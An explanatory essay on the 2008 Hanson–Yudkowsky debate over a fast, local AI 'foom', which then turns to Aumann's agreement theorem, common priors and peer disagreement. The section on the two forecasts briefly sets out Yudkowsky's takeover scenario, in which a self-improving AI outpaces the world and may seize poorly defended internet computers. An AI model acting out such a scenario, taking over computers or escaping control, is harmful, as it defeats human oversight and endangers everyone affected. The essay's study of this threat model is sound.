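# Why informed people keep disagreeing: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff and the search for the real point of dispute

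## The 2008 debate and the puzzle it poses

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was an exchange of blog posts about the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of it took place in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in human reasoning that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shared at the time. They argued over whether a single AI, starting out weak and unnoticed, could improve itself so quickly that it became more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought this was a real possibility, while Hanson considered it remote. After five weeks and about fifty posts, neither had changed the other's mind much.

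The debate is also interesting for a reason that has little to do with AI. Both men held that two people who reason well and know each other's opinions should not go on disagreeing. They accepted most of the same facts, wrote at great length, and spent much of the exchange trying to work out why they still disagreed. They therefore left an unusually thorough record of their failure to agree.

### The people and the sequence of events

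Before becoming an economist, Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's page on him. He had also trained in physics and philosophy. By 2013 he was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had founded in 2000. By 2013 the institute was dedicated to what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals stay good for people however powerful it becomes.

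Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which improves its own tools in private until it can burst out and take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The next day he offered the nearest real case he knew, that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart's team built computer tools for building better computer tools, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky's first long post followed on 18 November. The two then wrote almost daily until mid-December, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 8 December Yudkowsky wrote that he, like Hanson, felt burned by the conversation and doubted they would finish it. Two days later Hanson complained that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, and said there was not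 much there.

They debated in person in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience split 45 to 40 in Yudkowsky's favour before the debate and 33 to 32 in Hanson's afterwards. Hanson put his "win" in quotation marks and added that contrarians usually win such debates. A reader commenting under *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) pointed out that the margin had shifted by six votes while the total had fallen by twenty. The moderator reported many more undecided people than at the start, so the debate seems mainly to have made people less sure.

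In September 2013, MIRI published the posts as an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with a transcript of the Jane Street evening, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a later technical report by Yudkowsky. Outside readers also disagreed. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2013) was somewhat more convinced by Yudkowsky through most of the book but declined to say who was right. A blogger at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson, assuming superintelligence came at all, and was surprised that Hanson granted that assumption.

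The argument continued after the book. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a 2014 post by Hanson, prompted by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a 2017 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. Later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson traced his involvement in the wider discussion of AI risk to Yudkowsky. He still thought work on most problems should wait until they appear in substantial form, but allowed that there could be exceptions.

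### What they agreed on, and the gap that was left

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Foom* was the debaters' word for a very fast takeoff driven by an AI improving itself. A takeoff is *local* if one project or system pulls far ahead of all others, and *global* if the whole economy of AI systems speeds up together. An *emulation*, also called an "em" or an upload, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. In 2008, the rival route to machine intelligence was "hand-coded" AI, a mind that programmers design directly.

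On 18 November, in the post "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed seven points on which he thought the two of them agreed:

1. Machine intelligence would have an impact, and carry a risk, with almost no precedent, and it deserves thought now.
2. People could reach it by hand-coding, with a few big insights and lots of little ones, or by emulating real human brains.
3. It will more likely than not appear within a century, even if progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
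4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to try to believe the opposite.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
6. Long-term historical trends suggest something about the future, but not strongly.
7. Some people should be thinking about how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

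Yudkowsky disputed none of these in his reply. He objected only that Hanson gave him too much credit, since I. J. Good had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion long before. Both men also recommended cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of later revival. These agreements give little support to the idea that they disagreed because only one of them was open to strange conclusions.

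Hanson and Yudkowsky still differed modestly over which route would succeed first, with Hanson expecting emulation and Yudkowsky expecting hand-coding. Their one large disagreement, as Hanson framed it, was over how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

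That second figure is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky gave no overall probability when he listed his positions on 11 December. At Jane Street he spoke of "very strong reason to believe" in a localized explosion, which sounds like much more than 10%. So the true gap between their views was probably wider than the gap between the two figures.

### Two forecasts

Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive first, about two to six decades after 2008. Dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and he doubted the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The winners would then cut costs, mostly through many small improvements, and start selling emulations when these became cheaper than human workers. Knowledge would leak and competitors would copy it. The leader might make trillions, and a leading nation might dominate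 the world as Britain once did, but nobody would take over. The whole economy would settle into a new growth rate, doubling every week to month instead of roughly every sixteen years.

Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI that could eventually improve its own design. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and the process would then either stall or accelerate rapidly. He thought a smooth course between the two was unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. The AI might also gain a sudden boost by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. He thought the rapid phase could last less than a week, but said his argument would hold equally well if it lasted two years, and he refused to specify a growth curve. He expected the takeoff to be local because AIs with different designs cannot easily share what they learn, so the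 first system to improve itself substantially would keep most of the gains. He thought humanity would lose everything it valued unless that system's makers had shaped its goals with extreme care.

Both forecasts are radical. Hanson called his own scenario, in which the economy doubles every month, "Emulations Go Foom". In his closing summary, he said the real disagreement was about locality. He could imagine the whole AI sector growing very quickly, but not one project getting far ahead of the others.

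### Measuring the gap

A little probability theory makes the size of the disagreement clearer. A person's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before taking a given body of evidence into account. *Odds* express the same thing as a ratio, so that a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, one multiplies:

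new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If we take the figures in "Setting the Stage" as exactly 1% for Hanson and 10% for Yudkowsky, their odds of a sudden local takeoff are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Suppose a research result comes out, and both agree it is four times as probable if such a takeoff is coming as if it is not. Hanson's odds rise to 4 to 99, just under 4%, and Yudkowsky's rise to 4 to 9, about 31%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet Yudkowsky's odds are still eleven times Hanson's. Enough evidence of this kind would move both towards certainty, but the factor of eleven would remain as long as they weighed every item identically.

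Their disagreement can shrink if one of them revises his prior, if they change how they weigh some item of evidence, or if each treats the other's opinion as evidence. When a competent person who has thought hard about a question gives a different answer, that is a reason to suspect they know something. Both men knew Robert Aumann's theorem that ideal reasoners who start from the same prior and openly know each other's estimates must end up with the same estimate. Yudkowsky reminded the Jane Street audience of it, saying that he and Hanson should have agreed by now and that it was "really quite embarrassing" that they had not.

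Häggström reached the harsh conclusion that, by the debaters' own standards, their persistent disagreement was a sign that at least one of them was irrational. But he was not sure he accepted those standards. The theorem assumes a common prior, and since nobody can say which prior is objectively correct, he saw no compelling reason to call two people irrational merely for starting from different ones. That objection is fair in general, but its force here depends on whether the factor of eleven existed before either man saw any evidence or arose from how each of them used the evidence.

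### What "sharing the evidence" can mean

Hanson and Yudkowsky had shared their evidence by any ordinary standard. But sharing evidence involves several things, and they did some of them much better than others.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed most about plain facts. Before turning to the future, Yudkowsky checked whether they disagreed about the past by posting a history of the universe up to the origin of life. Hanson replied that he could not imagine Yudkowsky really expected him to dispute anything important in it, and quibbled only that life may have started before Earth existed. They disagreed more on some narrower matters, such as what caused the rise of farming and whether chip designers need the latest chips to keep up their pace. Yudkowsky also looked into the economics of growth only after readers pointed him to it. None of this seems large enough to explain the main dispute.

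Having heard the same arguments is a more demanding condition, and Hanson and Yudkowsky met it poorly. Each published his case where the other could read it, but that does not mean the other took it in. Hanson asked at one point whether he had completely failed to communicate. When he summarised Yudkowsky's vision of the future, Yudkowsky answered that the summary did not represent his views "even poorly". When Yudkowsky described what he took to be Hanson's scenario, he warned that he might well be attacking a straw man. Near the end, Hanson wrote that he did not yet understand one of Yudkowsky's main arguments, which was based on the difference between human and chimpanzee brains.

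Both men also drew on experience, which is very hard to convey to someone else. Hanson said his time in AI research led him to expect that progress in redesigning minds would be very hard. Yudkowsky said that he had spent his career trying to look inside the black box of the mind, and that he could not make himself believe in a future full of cheaper humans. Such remarks summarize thousands of particular cases, most of which the speaker could no longer list, so a listener can accept the conclusion on trust or reject it, but cannot check it case by case.

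Finally, people can differ in interpretation, assigning different likelihood ratios to the same fact. Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that chimpanzees are close relatives of humans with similar brains, and that humans are far more capable. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that a modest change in a mind's design can bring an enormous gain in power, since evolution had only about five million years to make changes. Hanson, writing after the 2011 debate, credited the human lead to culture. Once our ancestors could pass on what they learned precisely enough, knowledge accumulated, and this could explain the rest without a great advance in brain design. On that account, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is about as probable whether or not powerful design insights remain to be found, so its likelihood ratio is near one. More detail about chimpanzees would not have helped them much,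 because they first had to agree on what it would be evidence for.

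## When exchanging opinions must lead to agreement

The theorem behind Yudkowsky's embarrassment at Jane Street comes from Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and never tell each other what it was.

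Aumann illustrated the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The inference is harder if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Three heads in four tosses also give 2/3, so the listener cannot tell one toss from four. Aumann granted that a single round of revision might then leave their estimates different, but his theorem implies that they would keep revising until the estimates matched.

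### The theorem and its proof

Stating the result exactly requires a way to represent what people know. A *state* is one way the world might be, described in enough detail to settle every question at issue. An *event* is the set of states in which some claim is true. A person's *information partition* sorts the states into groups. She knows which group contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. Her *posterior* for an event is the probability she gives it after taking her information into account. It equals the prior probability of the states that are in both the event and the group she knows to contain the true state, divided by the prior probability of that whole group.

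An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The partitions determine which events qualify through a set of states, S. This set starts with the true state and expands to include every state that Alice cannot tell apart from it, then every state that Bob cannot tell apart from any of those, alternating between Alice and Bob until neither step adds a new state. Each cell of either partition then lies entirely inside or entirely outside S. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains all of S, because each link in "Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows" corresponds to one step of this expansion.

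Now suppose Alice and Bob share a prior p, and it is common knowledge that her posterior for an event E is a and his is b. Her posterior must then be a in every one of her groups inside S. For each such group G,

p(E and G) = a × p(G)

The groups do not overlap and together they fill S, so adding these equations gives p(E and S) = a × p(S). The same steps with Bob's groups give p(E and S) = b × p(S), so a = b. Both numbers are averages over the same set of states with the same weights, so they cannot differ. The proof needs the common prior here, because with different priors the weights would differ.

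### An exchange of opinions, step by step

Aumann did not describe how people come to have common knowledge of each other's opinions. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, by the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), describes a conversation that produces it. Two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. If their partitions are finite, they must reach the same posterior after a finite number of rounds. Each informative announcement splits someone's set of possible states into smaller sets, and a finite number of states can be split only so many times.

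For example, say there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Person A learns only whether the true state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. Person B learns only whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. Both estimate the probability that the state is in {3,4}. The true state is 1, so it is not. A knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and so assigns a probability of 1/3. B knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and so assigns 1/2.

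| Announcement | States it publicly rules out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | In these states A would have said 0 |
| B: 1/2 | 5, 6 | In these states B would have said 0 |
| A: 1/3 | 4 | In this state A would now be certain and would have said 1 |
| B: 1/3 | none | Both now know that the state is 1, 2 or 3 |

A and B could each predict the other's first announcement. B knew that A's number was 1/3, since A gives 1/3 in states 1 to 3 and also in states 4 to 6, and A knew that B's number was 1/2. They could still differ because their numbers were not common knowledge. B could not rule out state 4, in which A would not have known whether B's number was 1/2 or 0. In that state, hearing B say 1/2 would have made A certain, so when A repeated 1/3, B learned that the state was not 4. B then moved all the way to 1/3 rather than to a number between 1/3 and 1/2.

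Such exchanges can look deadlocked for a long time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 rounds and then agree in round n. In a later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they showed that an outsider who has only the transcript of a finite exchange of opinions can never rule out that it was perfectly rational. Five weeks without movement therefore do not by themselves prove that Hanson or Yudkowsky reasoned badly.

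Two people can also agree without having used everything they know between them. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin land, Bob sees another, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although they could have settled the question by sharing what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, and that exchanging opinions almost always leads to the same conclusion as pooling all the evidence.

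In a variant of the nine-state example, B's prior gives state 3 twice the weight of every other state, and both people know this. A opens with 1/3 as before. The four states B considers possible now have weights 1, 1, 2 and 1, and the event accounts for three of those five units, so B announces 3/5. A repeats 1/3, which rules out state 4. That leaves B with weights 1, 1 and 2, so B announces 1/2. Both now have the same information and know why they differ, yet A will keep saying 1/3 and B will keep saying 1/2 however long they continue. A's odds are 1 to 2 and B's are 1 to 1. This factor of two is the extra weight B's prior put on state 3, and it remains because talking removed only the part of the gap that came from different information.

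### How much talk agreement takes

An obvious excuse for real people is that they do not have time to share everything they know. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), set out expecting to confirm this and found that it was mostly wrong. He asked how many messages two people with a common prior need before their estimates come within a distance ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ as judged from that prior. The answer is at most

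1/(δ × ε²)

To agree within ten percentage points nine times out of ten, for example, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000, messages. Aaronson gave that figure in an interview, *An Evening With The Philosophical Muser #9*, and added that the real number would probably be much smaller. The formula does not depend on how much each person knows. The messages can be as crude as "high", "medium" or "low", though this makes the constant larger.

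In the proof, as long as the two are likely to disagree by more than ε, the next message is likely to shift someone's estimate by about that much. But a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and a random walk with steps of size ε reaches 0 or 1 after roughly 1/ε² steps.

This bound's success rate is an average over the shared prior, so it guarantees nothing in a situation that both people had thought very unlikely. The bound also covers only the first time their opinions come close, and they may diverge again. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) describes cases in which each person has made one of k possible observations and the number of steps needed for lasting agreement grows in proportion to k. Sharing the evidence is far quicker than trading opinions in those cases, because stating an observation would take only about log₂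 k bits, or ten bits when k is 1,024.

Reaching agreement also requires computation. Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With the tolerances above, that expression equals a billion. Aaronson conceded that the procedure was not practical, but he concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. His results support this conclusion much better for the length of the conversation than for the reasoning it requires.

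A conversation of this kind would also look odd. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that the chance is 90%. Using a result of Hanson's, Aaronson showed that Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she should not be able to predict whether it will be above or below hers. Her 90% already takes Bob's 5% into account, and if she could foresee that his reply would make her lower her estimate, she should have lowered it already. In a talk, *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), Aaronson said the nearest thing he had seen was two mathematicians at a blackboard who argue furiously and five minutes later are arguing just as furiously with their positions swapped. He compared two people who move gradually towards a compromise to hagglers.

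The 2008 debate did not follow this pattern. Before reading the other's next post, Hanson and Yudkowsky could each have predicted which side of his own view it would fall on. The opinions they stated cannot by themselves prove that they broke the rules, but their expectations about each other's opinions can. At least one of the theorem's premises must therefore have failed.

### Testing the premises on real people

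The people in Aumann's model report their opinions truthfully and believe each other's reports. Many real arguments don't meet these conditions, because people argue for fun or to support their own side. Dishonesty probably doesn't explain why Hanson and Yudkowsky kept disagreeing, since they spent many of their posts trying to make their actual views clearer.

They came less close to meeting the common-knowledge condition, because Hanson had to guess at Yudkowsky's probability. Strictly speaking, the theorem never applied to them, but later work has extended it to weaker conditions. One is *common p-belief*, in which each person thinks a fact has a probability of at least p, thinks there is a probability of at least p that the other does too, and so on. As *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) recounts, Monderer and Samet, and later Neeman, proved that if people share a prior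 and have common p-belief of each other's posteriors, those posteriors cannot differ by more than 1 − p. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with another weakened form of common knowledge.

How much this matters for the debate depends on the size of the gap. If Hanson was at 1% and Yudkowsky at 10%, they were nine percentage points apart. This form of the theorem allows a gap of up to ten points under common belief at the 90% level, so it allows their disagreement, even though their odds differed by a factor of eleven. If Yudkowsky was nearer 50%, the gap was about 49 points, and common belief at any level above about 51% would have ruled it out. His remarks at Jane Street suggest the larger gap, so vagueness about his number does little to excuse the disagreement.

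Aumann's proof relies on common knowledge of more than the two posteriors. The two people must also commonly know which prior they share, that each updates on it correctly, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that each updates only on truths. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), Harvey Lederman weakened these assumptions one at a time. In each case he constructed examples in which two people share a prior, update correctly and have common knowledge of their posteriors, yet still disagree. So being rational is not enough. Each must also be sure that the other is rational, and sure that the other is sure, which is difficult once they have begun to doubt each other's judgement.

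People also update imperfectly. Aumann pointed to the systematic biases described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and to Tversky's suggestion that people disregard information they find unpleasant. Even unbiased people can disagree, because the rule for updating covers evidence that rules states in or out, and much real evidence does not do that. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) describes two policymakers who share a prior of 40%, 30% and 30% over three outcomes. A scientific panel then reports that the true probabilities are either 30%, 37.5% and 32.5%, or else 33.5%, 40.5% and 26%. Each policymaker adopts whichever set is closer to the shared prior, but they measure closeness differently and so choose different sets. They would have agreed after any evidence that ruled states in or out. Reports about takeoff tend to resemble the panel's, since an expert who calls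 a scenario "plausible" has not ruled out any state of the world.

### Do rational people share a prior?

Most of the argument over the theorem concerns the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern subjective probability theory, disagreed. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) quotes him as allowing that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence in the same claim. It also quotes Aumann's admission in 1987 that the common prior "is not a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach". In 1976 Aumann had noted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other do disagree strongly about probabilities. He thought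 this evidence inconclusive, because each person may suspect the other of a mistake.

"Prior" has a wider meaning in this debate than "starting assumption." A prior over complete states of the world includes a probability for every piece of evidence under every hypothesis, so it also fixes all the likelihood ratios. In Aumann's model, it therefore makes no difference whether the two men started out a factor of eleven apart or ended up that far apart because they weighed the evidence differently. If Hanson and Yudkowsky weighed the chimpanzee evidence differently, either their priors differed or they had different information bearing on it, and exchanging opinions should have removed any difference due to information.

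David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people with different priors will converge in their forecasts if neither prior is dogmatic and both people observe the same complete and infinite stream of evidence, as *Change My View?* (2026) recounts. This is somewhat reassuring in a field with many repeated observations, but Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about an event that might happen once, and they had to form a view of it beforehand.

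Aaronson thinks the common prior is a bad idealization for understanding disagreement. He points out that Sunday school partly gives five-year-olds their priors; they are not updating a shared prior over religions on what the teacher tells them. He also doubts that anything could determine the one correct prior. Shared human genes couldn't, because a prior that covers everything must cover the possibility of being an extraterrestrial, and the extraterrestrial should then have the same prior. A mathematical rule that favours simple hypotheses couldn't either, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.

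### Hanson's argument from origins

Hanson had an unusual stake in this question, since he had published an argument that rational people must share a prior. In the standard models, everyone's prior is fixed and everyone knows it, so nobody can ask how he came to have his own. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, added an imaginary earlier stage at which a person does not yet know which prior he or anyone else will receive. The probabilities he would hold at that stage are his *pre-prior*. Hanson did not require that people share these. He imposed one condition, *pre-rationality*: a person's actual prior must equal what his pre-prior would become on learning who had received which prior. In symbols, with q as the pre-prior of person i and p₁ to pₙ as the priors everyone received,

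q(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Only the person's own prior appears on the right, so once he has taken it into account, he must believe that everyone else's priors carry no further information about E. He must also believe that his own prior would have been different only if E had actually been more or less likely.

That is hard to reconcile with what people believe about where their temperaments come from. Suppose a gene for optimism leads its carrier to give some event a probability of 70%, while the alternative gene would have led him to give it 30%. Pre-rationality requires that, before his genes were assigned, learning that he would get the optimistic gene would have raised his probability to 70%, and learning that he would get the other would have lowered it to 30%. But anyone who accepts Mendel's rules of inheritance knows that which gene a child gets has no bearing on, say, the size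 of the universe. The two numbers must therefore be equal, so his probability should not depend on his gene.

In Hanson's main example, two astronomers know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and they attribute the disagreement to different priors. Neither can consistently believe that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors. Each has to believe that the process that formed his own prior tracked the truth, and that the process that formed his colleague's did so only to the extent that it tracked his own. Ordinary explanations based on genes and upbringing apply equally to both men, so they don't support this belief. A better education would be a reason for confidence, but it counts as information rather than as part of the prior. Hanson concluded that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors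 must have the same prior.

He later wrote in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that most people who hear the argument seem persuaded by it, though few mention it when they summarize what is known about rationality. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* is more guarded. It describes the argument as "not clearly right", but says it would strongly support common priors if it were right.

Much depends on whether pre-rationality is a reasonable demand. One objection, raised in the discussion under *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, is that a modern person can believe he would have made far less rational probability judgements if he had been born in the Dark Ages, without believing that the facts would have been different. That belief seems sensible, yet it violates Hanson's condition. The reply there is that the two cases are not symmetrical, because the medieval person might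 well agree that his modern counterpart is more rational. This seems right, but it narrows the argument, because people would then have to take into account only the priors of those with an equal claim to be reasonable, rather than every prior they might have had. The narrower argument still applies to Hanson and Yudkowsky, unless one of them can show that his way of forming beliefs was better.

Aaronson replies that a person can work out what he would think with someone else's prior without being obliged to think it. He sees a person's prior as part of what makes him who he is. He admits that this cannot justify every prior, or the word "rational" would mean nothing. His reply may explain why people keep their priors, but it gives them no reason to expect their own to be more accurate than other people's, which a forecaster needs. Yudkowsky's position is closer to Aaronson's than to Hanson's,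 so the two debaters disagreed about the most contested premise of the theorem that made their disagreement embarrassing. Yudkowsky holds that justification has to stop somewhere, so discovering a bias in the process that produced a prior does not automatically oblige anyone to give up that prior.

### Agreement without a common prior

Some recent results drop the common prior, but each requires something else instead. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) require local consistency, which means that wherever two people could have the same information, they would form the same probabilities from it. Their example has four states, a, b, c and d. Alice initially splits all her probability equally between a and b, while Bob puts all of his on c and d. But if either learned that the state was a or b, they would split their probability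 equally between those two. When the state is a or b, Alice and Bob therefore both give each of the two a probability of 1/2, and this is common ground between them.

Local consistency, with some further conditions on how each person's beliefs fit together, is enough to rule out disagreement that both people are certain of. It is a weaker assumption than a common prior and easier to check. Local consistency fails in the second version of the nine-state example because A and B both end up knowing that the state is 1, 2 or 3 but give different numbers. It fails in the same way for Hanson and Yudkowsky if they had the same information about chimpanzees and humans but drew different conclusions.

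Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, counts the messages that two agents need when they start from different priors, with a view to AI systems that have to learn what people want. The number is at most of the order of

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states. Aaronson's bound has no such term. Thirty yes-or-no questions already produce more than a billion states, so giving up the common prior can make agreement enormously more expensive. Nayebi also shows that the agents can, with high probability, find a common prior. That makes the result less relevant to a pair like A and B, who understand each other's priors perfectly and each keep their own.

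*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) does not assume a prior, or even fixed probabilities in the world. Two learners who see different features of each case can still come to agree on accurate predictions by exchanging them. But they learn from a record of outcomes, either over a long series of cases or from a training sample, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had no such record for AI takeoffs.

### What follows for Hanson and Yudkowsky

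The theorem weakens one natural explanation of the debate, that each man knew things the other did not. Neither could pass on all his experience, but if they had shared a prior and trusted each other's reasoning, they would not have needed to. Tyler Cowen and Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Under those conditions, Yudkowsky could have learned most of what Hanson's experience implied about takeoff from how low Hanson's estimate stayed after weeks of argument, and Hanson could have learned from Yudkowsky's estimate in the same way.

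The theorem doesn't imply that Hanson and Yudkowsky should have settled on the midpoint between their forecasts. In the nine-state example, B moved all the way to A's number, and two people with different evidence for the same conclusion may both end up more confident than either was at the start. The theorem also doesn't favour either man's forecast, since two people can share a prior, reason flawlessly, agree, and still be wrong.

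By his own argument, Hanson could not attribute his disagreement with Yudkowsky to different priors unless he also believed that whatever formed his prior was better at tracking the truth about AI than whatever formed Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky could consistently keep a prior that Hanson did not share, but he still needed a reason to expect it to produce better forecasts. Each therefore had to explain why the other's opinion deserved less weight than his own.

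## When each side doubts the other's judgement

Four weeks into the debate, in *The Mechanics of Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky set takeoff aside and asked what could be going wrong when two people who know Aumann's theorem still disagree. He answered that they do not fully trust each other's reasoning, and used the example of a coin to show how even mild mistrust can keep them from agreeing.

### How discounting works

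Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and you and another person each have some evidence about the result. You announce an 80% chance of heads. The odds were 1:1 before any evidence, so a reliable reasoner who arrives at 80% must have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4:1 for heads. After hearing your estimate, the other person puts the chance of heads at 25%, or odds of 1:3.

If they took your evidence at face value, they multiplied your 4:1 by their own evidence and got 1:3. Their evidence must have been 1:12, which strongly favours tails. As long as it is independent of yours, you should accept their 25%, since it already includes everything you know.

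Now suppose the other person thinks you overrate your evidence. In Yudkowsky's version, your arguments felt like 40:1 evidence, you discounted them to 4:1 to allow for your own irrationality, and the other person discounted them further to 2:1. To get from 2:1 to 1:3, or 25%, they needed opposing evidence of only 1:6. If you still think your evidence is worth 4:1, you should multiply that by 1:6 to get 4:6, or 40%, while they stay at 25%.

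| How they counted your 4:1 | Evidence they must have had | Your answer if you stand by 4:1 |
|---|---|---|
| As 4:1 | 1:12 | 4:12, or 25% |
| As 2:1 | 1:6 | 4:6, or 40% |
| As 1:1, ignoring it | 1:3 | 4:3, or 57% |

The post mistakenly gives 57% for the case in which the other person counts your evidence as 2:1. Yudkowsky combines 2:1 with 1:6 to get 2:6, which is 25% again, the right answer if you accept their discounting of your evidence. If you stand by your 4:1, 57% is right only when the other person has ignored your evidence completely.

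His point holds despite the slip. Each of you can now work out how strong the other's evidence was, yet you still differ by fifteen percentage points. You differ only because you disagree about whether your evidence deserves 4:1 or 2:1, which is a question about you rather than the coin. Saying that you have already allowed for your biases does not help, because the other person knows that and thinks you did not allow enough. You can see your own reasoning better than they can, but you also have more reason to overrate it. Yudkowsky thought that once two people start arguing about which of these matters more, the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

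He also warned against treating a change of mind as a concession that the other person ought to repay. Moving towards someone's view is worthwhile only if it makes your own more accurate. He recalled reading that con artists make their victims feel trusted, so that the victims feel obliged to trust them in return.

### Three excuses for not moving

Yudkowsky listed three reasons that someone might give for continuing to disagree:

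- Clearly, the other person's arguments about the subject are flawed.
- Clearly, the other person has not taken my arguments into account, whereas I have understood and absorbed theirs.
- Clearly, the other person is biased in how much they trust themselves, whereas I discount my own beliefs and theirs even-handedly.

He pointed out that creationists use all three against scientists. He put "clearly" in each because someone who alleges a fault that outsiders cannot see should be less confident that the fault explains the disagreement.

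Hanson replied under the post that the excuses undermine themselves. Suppose Hanson knows that Yudkowsky would keep disagreeing only if one of the excuses clearly applied to Hanson. Hanson should then take Yudkowsky's persistence as evidence that one does apply, and back down. The disagreement can last only if Hanson doubts that Yudkowsky is so careful about when he disagrees. Anyone who relies on these excuses therefore assumes that his opponent does not trust him to use them properly.

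The next day, Yudkowsky used one of them himself. He objected to the description of a Friendly AI as a god ruling over people, and suggested that Hanson had probably not read all the posts explaining why it wouldn't be one. He may have been right. But Hanson had already complained of failing to get through to Yudkowsky, and if both complaints were fair, neither man could use his own as a reason to change his view less than the other did.

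### The restaurant bill

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which neither person has an obvious advantage. An *epistemic peer* is someone about as well informed and as good at judging the question as you are. Gutting used the term for people equal in virtues such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness. Kelly (2006) adopted it and added that peers must also know the same evidence and arguments.

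The standard example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). You and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but one friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times and usually agree, and when you haven't, each of you has been right equally often. Neither of you is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and neither feels more confident than usual. Christensen thinks you should consider the two answers about equally likely. Philosophers call this kind of response *conciliation*.

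Under Christensen's *independence requirement*, you must explain the disagreement without using your own reasoning about the disputed question. You may point out that your friend is drunk, but not that she got the wrong answer. This applies even if the shares really do come to $43 and the mistake is hers. If being right were reason enough not to move, you could also ignore seventeen expert calculators who all got $45, which Christensen thinks would be grossly irrational. If, with your own reasoning set aside, it is just as plausible that you made the mistake as that she did, you should come close to splitting the difference. If her record is slightly better than yours, you should move more than halfway toward her answer.

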